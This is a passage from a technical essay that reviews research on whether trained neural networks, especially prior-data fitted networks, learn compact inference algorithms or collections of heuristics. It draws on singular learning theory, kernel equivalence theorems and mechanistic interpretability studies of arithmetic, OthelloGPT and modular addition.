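up to a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Consider a single weight *w* between −1 and 1, with the best value at zero. If the loss is *w*², a tolerance of 0.0001 allows 1% of the range, and λ is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, the same tolerance allows 10% of the range, and λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect adds nothing to λ. In an ordinary statistical model, where every weight matters as in the *w*² example, λ is half the number of weights. In a neural network it can be far lower, so it serves as a count of the weights that effectively matter.

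For a Bayesian learner with *n* examples, the solution with the lowest value of

$$n L + \lambda \log n$$

wins, where *L* is its average loss. The loss term grows faster than the complexity term, so a simple but less accurate solution can win early and lose later. If the complex solution's loss is lower by 0.01 and its λ is higher by 20, the switch comes at about 20,000 examples. If the loss is lower by only 0.001, it comes at about 250,000.

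Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on the regression problem of Raventós and colleagues. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended up close to the weighted average over stored tasks, and those trained on 362 or more ended up at ridge regression. Networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it.

To estimate λ, the researchers took random steps around the trained weights and measured how much the loss rose on average. For networks that memorized, λ increased with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression at about the number where transient generalization began, as the theory predicts. With very few tasks, memorizing is both simpler and more accurate, so those networks memorized without generalizing first. However, the estimates stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, and the researchers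 suggest that the networks may have stored the tasks only approximately.

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) connect λ to description length. Their code gives a solution a shorter codeword if more of the weight settings make nearly the same predictions. In the network with 40 one-bit weights, the function that leaves 30 weights free would take ten bits. They prove that sending *n* data points with such a code takes about λ log *n* more bits than the shortest possible average length. For a million data points and a million weights that all matter, the excess is about 10 million bits. In a network of the same size where λ is only 100, it is about 2,000 bits. This answers the simplest form of the objection from overparameterization, because a huge network can hold a solution with a short description.

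They tested this connection on Pythia, a family of language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, by rounding the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ needed finer rounding, and the relationship was nearly linear over much of training. The estimates also rose during training, so these models became harder to compress as they learned.

An algorithm that is short as a program can have a long description in this code. A program can repeat a line a thousand times without getting longer, but a stack of layers needs separate weights for each successive repetition. A transformer applies the same weights to every position in its input, but in parallel, so no repetition can build on the result of the one before. Algorithms that work through many candidates one after another may therefore be short as programs but long as networks.

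### A race between circuits

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, explain the same experiments by how fast the network learns. They gave a small transformer 100 labeled items followed by one of those items without its label. The network could either copy the label from the list or memorize the label of every item in the training set. It memorized when the training set had fewer than about 10,000 items and learned to copy when it had more.

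In their theory, separate circuits memorize and copy, and their outputs are added together. The copying circuit develops at a rate proportional to the errors that the memorizing circuit still makes. If memorization is complete before the copying circuit has developed, no errors remain and the network never learns to copy. The time needed to memorize grew roughly as the number of items to the power 0.7, so ten times as many items took about five times as long. The time needed to learn copying depends on the length of the list, not on the size of the training set. The threshold is the number of items at which the two times are equal.

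This theory predicts that the threshold grows with list length to the power 1.43, and the measured exponent was 1.41. Nguyen and Reddy also checked whether the memorizing circuit had run out of capacity. On its own, it could learn training sets of up to 50,000 items, five times the threshold. The networks therefore learned to copy even when they had the capacity to memorize.

Another experiment shows how much the path of training matters. When labels are random, the more common label in the list is slightly more likely to be the right answer, because the list contains a copy of the item the network must label. This weak clue is enough to get the copying circuit started. When Nguyen and Reddy put exactly 50 of each label in every list, far fewer networks learned to copy. Copying was still just as simple and accurate, but the early steps toward it no longer reliably reduced the loss.

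Hubinger and colleagues noted that a large part of an optimization algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance at all. If so, training might never find a search procedure, however short it is, which is a problem for the argument that training favors short procedures.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The theories disagree about why generalization is sometimes temporary. Wurgaft and colleagues and Carroll and colleagues argue that the advantage of a more accurate solution eventually outweighs that of a simpler one. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, the general copying circuit disappears only if something weakens it. Weight decay, which many training methods include, can do this because it constantly pulls the weights slightly toward zero. Once the network has slowly memorized the data, the copying circuit is no longer needed to keep the loss low, and weight decay can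 erase it. Without weight decay, the circuit stayed in their model. Very long training runs on the same circuits, with and without weight decay, would therefore help distinguish the theories.

Another good test is to change how fast a network learns one circuit without changing what that circuit computes, because this leaves the complexity of both solutions the same. Gibson and colleagues did this in their transformers trained on Markov chains. When they slowed the learning of the generalizing circuit, the threshold of about 94 chains roughly doubled, which supports Nguyen and Reddy's explanation of the first switch. They also gave the memorizing circuit the identity of the chain generating the sequence, and the threshold rose tenfold. That result is harder to interpret because this information makes memorizing simpler as well as faster.

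Gibson and colleagues also found signs of a second threshold, at about 7,000 chains, which they attribute to capacity. Between the two thresholds, the network generalizes first and later memorizes. Above the second, it should generalize indefinitely because it can't store and retrieve so many chains. Waiting for the network to switch to memorizing would take too long, so they estimated this threshold by measuring how much longer the general solution lasted as they added chains, then extrapolating.

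The outcome in linear regression is less clear. According to the Bayesian theory, a network should always switch from ridge regression to memorizing eventually, but Carroll and colleagues never saw this with 362 tasks or more. A list of 362 tasks contains only 2,896 numbers, about a thousandth of the number of weights, although using the list also takes weights. As explanations, they consider limited capacity, too little training, and a late stage of training in which many weights collapse toward zero and may make further changes difficult. They also allow that gradient descent may differ from Bayesian learning. Larger networks, longer runs and a way to prevent the collapse would test the first three explanations.

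Wurgaft and colleagues expect transformers trained on 256 or 512 tasks to go back to memorizing if trained for long enough, but their runs of 100,000 steps ended before that happened. During those runs, the transformers moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorizing predictor, but faster toward the memorizing one. Raventós and colleagues had reported that, above their task-diversity threshold, training only brings transformers closer to ridge regression.

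The theories are partly compatible, because memorizing more tasks takes both more bits and more time. The experiments with slowed circuits and balanced labels best separate the two effects, and both support the explanation based on speed. They show that simplicity alone doesn't determine which solution a network learns, although simple solutions may often be the fastest to learn.

### Double descent

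Defenders of the compression argument also answer the overparameterization objection by arguing that larger models can be simpler. They cite double descent, in which error on new data falls, rises, and then falls again as networks trained on the same data get larger. The error peaks when networks are just large enough to fit every training example. Networks beyond the peak can fit the data in many ways, which leaves more room for simplicity bias to select a good solution.

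A linear model shows how extra weights can help. To produce the output 1 from a single input of 0.1, the model needs a weight of 10. If it also receives a second input of 1, the smallest weights that produce the same output are about 0.10 and 0.99. The larger model fits the example just as well with much smaller weights, so its output changes less when the inputs change.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that as a neural network gains parameters, flat solutions, where the loss barely changes when the weights move, take up a larger share of the possible weight settings, and that these solutions tend to be compressible. The paper also cites a finding that larger language models generate sequences with lower Kolmogorov complexity.

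However, double descent is weak evidence about today's networks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that it generally doesn't appear when researchers scale up language models, and that parameter count may be a poor measure of a model's complexity. A solution with small weights isn't necessarily a short program either.

Larger networks could be more strongly biased toward simplicity among equally accurate solutions and still be more likely to learn a complex solution when it is more accurate. This would reconcile the evidence from double descent with the finding that wider transformers memorize more. Beyond the double descent peak, all the candidate solutions fit the training data, so simplicity can decide between them. In the task-diversity experiments, memorizing has a lower loss than the simpler solution, and a wider network is better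 able to reach that lower loss.

### When the datasets never run out

Most of these experiments reuse a fixed set of tasks, whereas a PFN with a continuous prior has an unlimited supply. As the number of tasks goes to infinity, the predictions of the memorizing and generalizing predictors converge, so memorizing no longer gives a lower loss.

All the theories agree about this case. Carroll and colleagues' transformer approached ridge regression and stayed there when the supply of tasks was unlimited. When Nguyen and Reddy drew new items at every training step, the memorizing circuit could not reduce the loss, so the remaining errors kept training the copying circuit. Training therefore should not push a PFN to store its training datasets, even if it is large enough to do so, because the stored answers would be useless. This is different from a pressure to compress.

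A short general procedure still competes with a long collection of heuristics that also works on new datasets. Unlimited data can favor the longer collection if it is more accurate. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) found that networks select features much as an ideal compressor would. With little data, they rely on simple shortcuts. They move to more complex features once there is enough data for the gain in accuracy to outweigh the extra description length.

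Suppose a long map has a λ that is 100 higher than a short one's, but its forecasts are better by 0.004 bits per dataset, the margin by which exact coin forecasts beat the share-of-heads rule. By the formula from singular learning theory, the long map takes the lead after about 470,000 datasets. After ten million, its extra complexity counts for about 2,300 bits against it, and its extra accuracy for 40,000 bits in its favor. If the two maps were equally accurate, the short one would still lead by about 2,300 bits.

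A preference for simplicity can also favor heuristics over general inference. Early in training, Gibson and colleagues' transformers all predicted the next symbol from how often each symbol had appeared, ignoring the current symbol. With an unlimited supply of chains, they used this rule for a while, then abruptly learned to count transitions, which gives the correct answer. On a harder problem, a network might keep using such a rule much longer, especially if partial progress toward the correct procedure doesn't reduce the loss.

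So premise 3 holds only in a weak form for PFNs. Large networks can favor short maps early in training and when the alternatives are about equally accurate, but "short" refers to the network's own encoding, in which repeated steps add a lot of length. For coins and linear regression, the exact procedure is also short, so accuracy and simplicity both favor it. For causal graphs and programs, exact inference may require more computation than the network can perform. If many special-purpose rules then give better approximations than one compact procedure, little pushes a large network with unlimited data toward the compact one.

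## Networks as kernel machines and interpolators

The argument so far depends on a trained network carrying out some procedure, whether compact or sprawling. One objection is that gradient descent only ever produces prediction by similarity. If so, a PFN blends the answers it learned for similar training datasets, and it contains no inference procedure that could be a search. This objection is based on the mathematics of kernels.

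### Predicting by similarity

A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. For numbers, a common choice is the Gaussian kernel, *K*(*x*, *x*′) = exp(−(*x* − *x*′)²/2). It equals 1 when the inputs are identical and falls toward zero as they move apart.

Suppose the training examples are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 9), which all lie on the curve *y* = *x*², and the task is to predict *y* at *x* = 2. The kernel scores of the three examples are 0.135, 0.607 and 0.607. Dividing them by their sum gives weights of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. The prediction is the weighted average of the *y* values, which is 4.5, while the true value is 4. Statisticians call this method Nadaraya–Watson regression.

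A kernel machine is more flexible, because training also chooses a coefficient for each example:

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i) + b$$

With *b* = 0 and coefficients that make the machine reproduce all three examples exactly, the prediction at *x* = 2 is 5.3.

Far from the examples, both methods fail. But this is the fault of the Gaussian kernel, not of kernel machines in general. With the kernel (1 + *xx*′)², the coefficients come out as 1/3, −1/2 and 1/6, and the machine computes *x*² exactly for every *x*:

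| Method | Prediction at *x* = 2 | Prediction at *x* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, Gaussian kernel | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Kernel machine, Gaussian kernel | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Kernel machine, kernel (1 + *xx*′)² | 4.0 | 100.0 |
| True value | 4.0 | 100.0 |

### The neural tangent kernel and Domingos's theorem

Gradient descent involves a kernel because a training step on one example also changes the predictions for others. Write *f*(*x*) for the output of a network with weights *w*. The gradient of *f*(*x*) lists how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly. A small step on example *xᵢ* changes the output at *x* in proportion to the product of the two gradients:

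$$K_w(x, x_i) = \nabla_w f(x) \cdot \nabla_w f(x_i)$$

This is the tangent kernel. It is large when the outputs for the two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way.

The tangent kernel depends on the weights, so it normally changes during training. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) proves that as the layers become infinitely wide, the kernel converges to a fixed formula and stays constant during training. Training with squared error then yields a kernel machine plus the function the network computed at initialization. The architecture and initialization scheme determine the similarity score before training, and training only chooses the coefficients.

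Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, extended the idea to networks of any size. The theorem adds up the changes over the whole course of training, in the limit of very small steps:

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_i a_i(x) \int K_{w(t)}(x, x_i)\,dt$$

Here *f*₀ is the network before training, the integral is the "path kernel", and *aᵢ*(*x*) is an average of how strongly the loss on example *i* pushed the output up or down. Domingos says a kernel machine "simply memorizes the data" and compares new inputs with it. On this view, a network's weights are a superposition of its training examples, which would explain why performance can drop quickly as inputs move away from the nearest training example. Domingos also doubts the common belief that deep learning discovers new representations.

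For a PFN, each training example is a simulated dataset and a query. The theorem therefore expresses the answer for a new dataset as a sum over perhaps millions of training datasets, each weighted by its similarity to the new one. If that is all the network does, diverse training only provides training datasets that are more similar to the new one, and the network doesn't have to learn general inference or search.

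*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) derives a version of the kernel equivalence that holds exactly for finite networks and finite training steps. The finite step size of real training is therefore not the main weakness of the argument.

### Why a kernel formula does not rule out an algorithm

A more serious problem is that the coefficients in the theorem depend on the query *x*, which Domingos acknowledges is not the case in an ordinary kernel machine. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) finds this dependence hard to interpret. It points out that, strictly speaking, the theorem shows that the network's rate of change is a kernel machine at each moment of training.

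The path kernel also depends on the weights that training passed through, so nobody can write it down before training the network. If training finds weights that compute *x*², the formula still holds, with a kernel for which the sum equals *x*². *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) notes that any learning algorithm counts as a kernel method if the kernel may depend on the training data. The theorem can therefore describe a network that runs an algorithm as a kernel machine, so it cannot show that a network doesn't run one.

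A network with a single hidden unit shows how training can change the tangent kernel. Its input has two coordinates, and its output is *u*(*v*₁*x*₁ + *v*₂*x*₂), where *u*, *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the weights. If *u* starts at 0.1 and the other two weights at zero, the kernel is 0.01(*x*₁*x*₁′ + *x*₂*x*₂′), which weights the two coordinates equally. Suppose the correct output is just *x*₁. Training moves *u* and *v*₁ to about 1 and leaves *v*₂ near zero. The kernel becomes about 2*x*₁*x*₁′ + *x*₂*x*₂′, so the coordinate that determines the correct output now has twice the weight of the other. Researchers call such changes feature learning.

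Even very wide networks can learn features. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) divides the infinite-width limits into those where the kernel stays fixed and those where the network learns features, and describes the lack of feature learning as a fatal weakness of the neural tangent kernel as a model of real networks. Which limit applies depends on how the starting weights and learning rates scale with width. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) finds that, under the scaling the 2020 paper proposes, the features change substantially during training and remain diverse.

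The difference matters most when the right answer has little to do with closeness. In modular addition, numbers wrap around, so 8 + 7 is 3 on a 12-hour clock. *Why Do You Grok?* studies two-layer networks that learn this on a clock with *p* hours. As long as the kernel stays fixed, the networks can fit their training examples perfectly, but they provably fail on new ones unless they have trained on nearly all possible examples. Later in training, the kernel changes and the networks generalize. A network that fits the data with small weights can generalize from a fraction of the possible examples that shrinks roughly as 1/*p*.

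Kernel machines can make the same transition if they learn their kernel. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) shows this for modular arithmetic. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) explains that the learned features implement an algorithm that turns the numbers into waves, multiplies the waves, and converts the result back. Researchers had already found the same algorithm in transformers. A kernel machine can therefore run a general algorithm.

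Courtois and colleagues nevertheless agree with Domingos, partly because of an experiment in which a network had to fill in a shape given its outline. A simple algorithm can do this by moving along each row of pixels and switching between "outside" and "inside" at every outline pixel, which amounts to computing a running parity. The trained network's output overlapped with the correct shapes by 99.80%, but by only 51% on a more convoluted shape, so it had not learned the algorithm.

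The smaller experiments came out differently. One used a network that could represent the exact solution for a single row of 128 pixels. When it was wide enough, it trained successfully on rows with 10 marked pixels and had an error of 10⁻⁷ on rows with 20. Slight changes to the design made training fail. Another network had to decide whether the middle of a row lay between two marks. Plain gradient descent, which the theorem covers, trained it to answer correctly for all 2,016 possible inputs, at most about half of which had been available in training. These results support the view that gradient descent often fails to find an available algorithm, but not the stronger view that it can never find one.

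### Similar datasets and similar data points

Interpolation between training datasets can even be exact Bayesian inference if the same datasets keep recurring. In the simulation with fair and bent coins, averaging the fourth flip over all rounds that began with three heads gave the correct forecast.

This method fails for larger datasets. A table with ten rows and five yes-or-no columns can be filled in 2⁵⁰ ways, about a million billion. If all were equally likely and training used ten million tables, the training table closest to a new one would typically differ from it in about seven of the 50 entries, which could easily change the answer.

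A better similarity score would match datasets that look different but require the same forecast. For coins, it is enough to compare the number of heads and the number of flips. For parities, two datasets can contain different strings and still have the same secret, so matching them would require inferring something about the secret from each dataset. The kernel would then perform the inference, so it would be misleading to say that the network merely interpolates.

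A network can also use similarity in another way, by comparing the data points inside the dataset it has just received. Attention is well suited to this. The row with the hidden value produces a vector called a query, and each of the other rows produces a key and a value. Attention averages the values, giving each one a weight proportional to exp(*k* · *q*/*h*²), where *k* is the key, *q* is the query and *h* sets how quickly the weights fall off. Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression*, show that this is the weighted average from the three-point example. If keys and queries have length 1, then

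$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert k - q \rVert^2 = 1 - k \cdot q$$

so the weights are proportional to Gaussian kernel scores with a bandwidth, or width, of *h*. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) accordingly calls Nadaraya–Watson regression an early precursor of attention. One difference is that Nadaraya–Watson regression relies on distance between inputs alone, while attention learns which aspects of the inputs matter for predicting the answers, as *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) explains.

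A network could receive the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 9) as rows of a dataset it has never encountered. In a forward pass, attention could interpolate between them to produce 4.5 at *x* = 2, and the same network weights would work for any other three rows. This doesn't require a stored answer for any similar dataset.

For some priors, such a computation is exact inference. In a Gaussian process, a common prior over functions, the kernel specifies how strongly the function's values at two points vary together. The posterior mean is the prediction of a kernel machine fitted to the dataset. With a Gaussian kernel, a prior mean of zero and no noise, the posterior mean is the 5.3 in the table. Computing it, like ridge regression, only requires solving linear equations, so it is general inference without hypothesis search. A single attention step gives only a cruder estimate of 4.5, though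 further layers could improve on it.

Training adds a suitable similarity score. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (Collins, Parulekar and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a single attention unit trained on many regression tasks. It proves that the best unit gives weight only to close points if the functions in training change quickly, and averages over a wider area if they change slowly or the data are noisy. For constant functions, it should average all the points equally. In tests, the unit performed worse on functions that changed at a different rate from those in training. The width of the averaging thus contains the prior, and the unit applies that width to every dataset, including those it doesn't suit.

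Large PFNs also appear to use similarity within the dataset. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used 49 datasets to examine three networks that classify table rows. In one of them, TabPFNv2, attention in a late layer concentrates on a few labeled rows. An attention-weighted vote among those rows' labels had an average correlation of 0.89 with the network's predicted probabilities. When the researchers made attention in that layer uniform, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, no better than always guessing the most common class.

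Another network, TabICLv2, is about as accurate but behaves differently. Biloš and colleagues could reproduce most of its predictions by averaging its internal vectors for each class and choosing the class whose average was closest to the new row's vector. This rule had an accuracy of 0.854, compared with 0.864 for the network itself and only 0.470 for the attention vote. The researchers caution that they are describing how the two networks behave, not how they compute internally. The vote also matched TabPFNv2 less well when there were many classes. Even so, the experiment with uniform attention shows that TabPFNv2 depends on comparing the rows it has just received.

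Similarity between points doesn't help with every problem. If a secret parity is equally likely to include or exclude each position, flipping one bit of a string changes its label half the time. The labels of the closest strings then reveal nothing on their own, and a kernel based on the number of differing bits would do no better than guessing. Kernel smoothing can therefore do general inference without search when nearby points have related answers, but this gives little reason to expect that it can do so for parities or programs.

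### How far trained PFNs are from the exact answer

If PFNs only interpolated between training datasets, they should do worst where training examples are sparse. Testing this requires a reference close to the exact posterior, which is hard to obtain for the elaborate priors of current PFNs. Hülskamp and colleagues therefore used a simpler prior, in which a small neural network with random weights assigns a label to each row. For each test task, they ran 24 MCMC chains with 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps each, then pooled the results. Adding chains beyond about 12 made little difference.

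The PFNs came close to this reference on datasets of 4 to 4,096 rows but were slightly worse. The remaining error was concentrated in a few inputs near the boundary between the two classes. The worst 10% of inputs accounted for 60 to 66% of the error on datasets of 64 rows, and for over 80% on datasets of 1,024 rows or more. The worst 10% of tasks never accounted for more than a third of the error.

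The PFN's error was small but larger than the reference's own error. With 64 rows, the PFN was 1.7 times as far from the pooled chains as a single chain was, and with 4,096 rows it was 5.5 times as far. For a PFN that had seen fewer large datasets in training, the ratios were 3 and 11.

Hülskamp and colleagues also multiplied the features by 1.5, 2 or 3, producing inputs that were unlikely in training. The prior draws the labeling network independently of the features, so this shift doesn't change the correct posterior for a given dataset and wouldn't affect an exact Bayesian procedure. But the PFN's gap to the reference grew with the scaling on all datasets of 64 rows or more.

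Independently trained PFNs also disagreed with each other. For small versions of TabICLv2, the share of real-data predictions where two networks disagreed on the class fell quickly at first as training data increased, but then only from 9.1% to 7.6%. Enlarging the networks from 1.5 million to 9 million weights reduced this share from 7.5% to 5.9%. Hülskamp and colleagues think the networks probably differ most on inputs that are rare under the prior.

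These results count against the idea that PFNs have learned exact inference for every possible dataset. An exact procedure would not depend on how common an input was in training, and two networks that both learned it would agree. The results are weaker evidence that PFNs interpolate between datasets. The unit that Collins and colleagues studied compares points within a dataset, and it also gets worse on unfamiliar functions because training tuned its averaging width. A collection of heuristics would probably fail on rare inputs too, since such inputs barely affect the training loss.

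The concentration of errors gives a slight reason to doubt that a PFN interpolates between training datasets. If it failed mainly because a new dataset had no close match in training, we might expect most of the error to come from a few unusual datasets. Much more of it came from a few difficult inputs spread across many datasets. This isn't decisive, because each training example includes a query as well as a dataset, and a query near the boundary could also lack a close match.

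### Frequencies inside PFNs

If a PFN compares data points, it would benefit from adjusting its similarity score to each dataset. When a function oscillates quickly, fairly close points can have unrelated values, but when it oscillates slowly, distant points are still informative. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal representation of the function's frequency in seven PFNs.

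They gave the networks datasets made from sine waves and trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers, to predict the waves' frequency. The probe predicted it accurately in all seven PFNs, with an *R*² of at least 0.95. One PFN had trained only on data from decision trees, whose outputs jump between constant levels and contain no waves. Its probe reached 0.951, compared with 0.089 for the same network with random weights.

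To check that the networks use this information, Sharma and colleagues ran a network on two sine waves of different frequencies and copied part of its internal state from one run into the other. In a larger network, also trained only on decision trees, they copied the 16 of 192 directions most closely related to frequency. This moved the predictions about 68% of the way toward those for the other wave, compared with 6% when they copied 16 random directions.

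They also trained a separate decoder that turns the internal state of one PFN into an explicit kernel for a Gaussian process. Predictions made with this kernel were competitive with those of two methods that fit a kernel to each dataset separately, and the decoder was about 200 times faster. When the decoder used an untrained PFN's internal state instead, its error in reconstructing one standard kernel rose from 0.006 to 0.519. The trained PFN had therefore computed much of what is needed to specify a suitable similarity score for the dataset.

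This goes beyond smoothing with a fixed width, and it is hard to explain as recall of similar training datasets, at least for the network trained only on decision trees. But it is not evidence of hypothesis search. The researchers built a list of frequencies into the decoder, so the probability it assigns to each one does not show that the PFN itself scores candidates. Inside the PFN, they found a representation of the frequency that affects the output, but they found no separate candidates with scores. They say their experiments do not show how attention constructs the representation.

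The representation was also less clear when a signal combined two waves. A linear probe for both frequencies and both amplitudes reached an *R*² of only 0.50 in one PFN, and the amplitudes were not recoverable at all in another. A single frequency is one number that a network might estimate directly from the data, whereas a causal graph or a program has many parts that must fit together.

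## Collections of heuristics inside trained networks

A network could also handle a problem with many parts by learning a large collection of heuristics. If training tends to produce such collections even where a short algorithm exists, premises 2 and 3 become doubtful. Arithmetic is a good test case because it has a short algorithm, the one children learn at school.

### Arithmetic in language models

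Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion weights, Pythia with 6.9 billion, and GPT-J, without giving any of them extra training in arithmetic. Most of the detailed results are for the smaller Llama 3, which represents every number up to 1,000 as a single token.

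They mainly used activation patching. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced one component's output with its output on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. A few attention operations copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the later layers produced the answer. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all but the important components with average values, the model kept 96% of its performance.

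They then patched individual neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the current vector and adds a fixed pattern, scaled by that number, to the vector. For each of the four operators, 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or about 1.5% of the neurons in those layers, were enough to get the right answers.

One of these neurons responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when one of the two input numbers is even or falls in a certain range. The researchers defined several such types and matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator to at least one type.

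A few rules like this can together determine an answer that none of them determines alone. Suppose one rule adds a point to every result from 150 to 180, another to every result ending in 8, and a third to every result that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy the first two rules, and of these only 158 satisfies the third, so it is the only number with three points.

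To test whether the model depends on such rules, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on the problems that type covers, and by less on other problems. In Pythia, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined, so the heuristics don't seem to have replaced an earlier algorithm.

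This is strong evidence about these models, but it may not extend to all language models. A model that receives 226 as one symbol doesn't get the separate digits that people work through when adding long numbers. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that process one digit at a time might work differently. They also note that people chose the types of heuristic, so the classification may impose human categories on the network.

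### Comparing centimeters with meters

In June 2026, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, reported a similar result for questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The exact answer depends on the sum of two differences between logarithms, one for the numerals and one for the units:

$$\log_{10}\frac{110}{1.2} + \log_{10}\frac{0.01}{1} = 1.96 - 2 = -0.04$$

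The sum is negative, so the second length is larger. In all seven models tested, accuracy was high when this sum was far from zero, but fell as the sum approached zero.

The researchers then fitted simple formulas to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer. The table shows how well four of these formulas predicted the preferences of Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. Close comparisons are those where the sum is within 0.2 of zero, so one length is at most about 1.6 times the other.

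| Information in the formula | *R*², all comparisons | *R*², close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The exact sum | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both lengths in a common unit | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| The two differences | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only the signs of the two differences | 0.817 | 0.763 |

The signs record which numeral is larger and which unit is larger. They can't guarantee a correct answer on their own, because they are the same when comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m, where the second length is larger, as when comparing 130 cm with 1.2 m, where the first is larger. Yet they predict the model's preferences well in close cases, which suggests that the model relies on rough cues.

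The researchers also located the two differences in the models' internal vectors and replaced them with values from other questions. This changed the answers as predicted more often than replacing the two lengths expressed in a common unit. The result is weaker evidence, because a model that applied the exact rule would also add the two differences and pass the test.

Sasaki and colleagues caution that their methods do not rule out exact computation, which may coexist with heuristics in the same model. A related model that writes out its reasoning before answering often converts the units correctly.

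### When a list of rules stops being short

Both of these studies examined general language models, whereas OthelloGPT was trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million weights, trained on lists of moves from random games. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The network's input doesn't include the board, so it has to infer the position from the moves.

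*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin, JackS and colleagues, 2024) found 610 neurons that respond almost exactly when the board contains one of a few patterns that make a particular move legal. Neurons in just three layers detect 75% of the game's 1,036 such patterns in this way. Other rules predict who owns which disc. One treats B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's after a move at A4 if B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the error. According to the post, the network probably has only a collection of independent rules, but the evidence doesn't rule out a short algorithm as well.

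A short description of the 1,036 patterns does exist. This program lists them all:

```python
R=range(8)
[(x,y,a,b,k)for x in R for y in R
 for a in(-1,0,1)for b in(-1,0,1)if a or b
 for k in R[2:]if x+k*a in R and y+k*b in R]
```

Here *x* and *y* give the square of the move, *a* and *b* the direction of the line, and *k* the distance to the player's own disc at the far end. The program has about 130 characters, or 1,050 bits. Writing down one pattern separately takes about 12 bits: six for the square, three for the direction and three for the distance.

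In general, if each rule takes *r* bits and the algorithm takes *A* bits, a collection of *m* rules is shorter as long as

$$m < \frac{A}{r}$$

In this case, the list is shorter than the program up to a limit of about 88 patterns. It is therefore shorter on a 4 × 4 board, which has 68 patterns, but longer on a 5 × 5 board, which has 176. On the full board, the list takes about 12,400 bits, nearly 12 times as many as the program.

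A network's weights can't easily exploit this saving. OthelloGPT holds the whole board in one vector, so the weights that detect a pattern in one corner don't detect the same pattern in another. One commenter on the post noted that even a general pattern detector would have to repeat its check for every square within one forward pass. If each repetition needs its own weights, the algorithm takes about as many weights as the list.

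Another commenter argued that any short program looks like a mass of unrelated local checks when all its steps run at once. He suggested calling a network's circuit an algorithm if a short program could generate the circuit. By that standard, the pattern neurons may well be an algorithm, and the rules for guessing who owns a disc are better examples of heuristics. Those rules may also reflect the network's limited depth, since the obvious way to work out the board takes up to 60 consecutive steps.

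### The Clock and the Pizza

Modular addition is the best-known case where researchers did find a compact algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers from 0 to 58, with sums wrapping around to 0 at 59. Many of the networks placed the numbers on a circle, but they used the circle in two different ways.

The Clock algorithm, which other researchers had discovered earlier, adds angles. On an ordinary clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90, which add up to 390 degrees, the position of 1. Adding angles requires multiplying parts of the two inputs, which attention can do.

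The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies toward 3, and the midpoint of 8 and 10 lies toward 9. Both pairs add up to 6 on the clock, and both midpoints are on the line from 3 to 9. Every sum has its own line through the center, so the network only has to identify the midpoint's line, which doesn't require multiplication.

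For inputs *a* and *b*, the two algorithms give a candidate answer *c* the scores

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

where *w* is the angle between neighboring numbers. The extra factor in the Pizza score is close to zero when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the center and says little about the sum.

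Networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer on another. One Pizza network had an accuracy of 32.8% when the researchers left it with a single circle, and 91.4% with three.

The algorithm a network learned depended on details of its design. Networks with fixed, uniform attention learned the Pizza algorithm, while those with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock algorithm. When the researchers gradually changed the design from one to the other, the learned algorithm switched abruptly. Some networks may combine the two algorithms. Both algorithms compute the sum directly, without searching for it.

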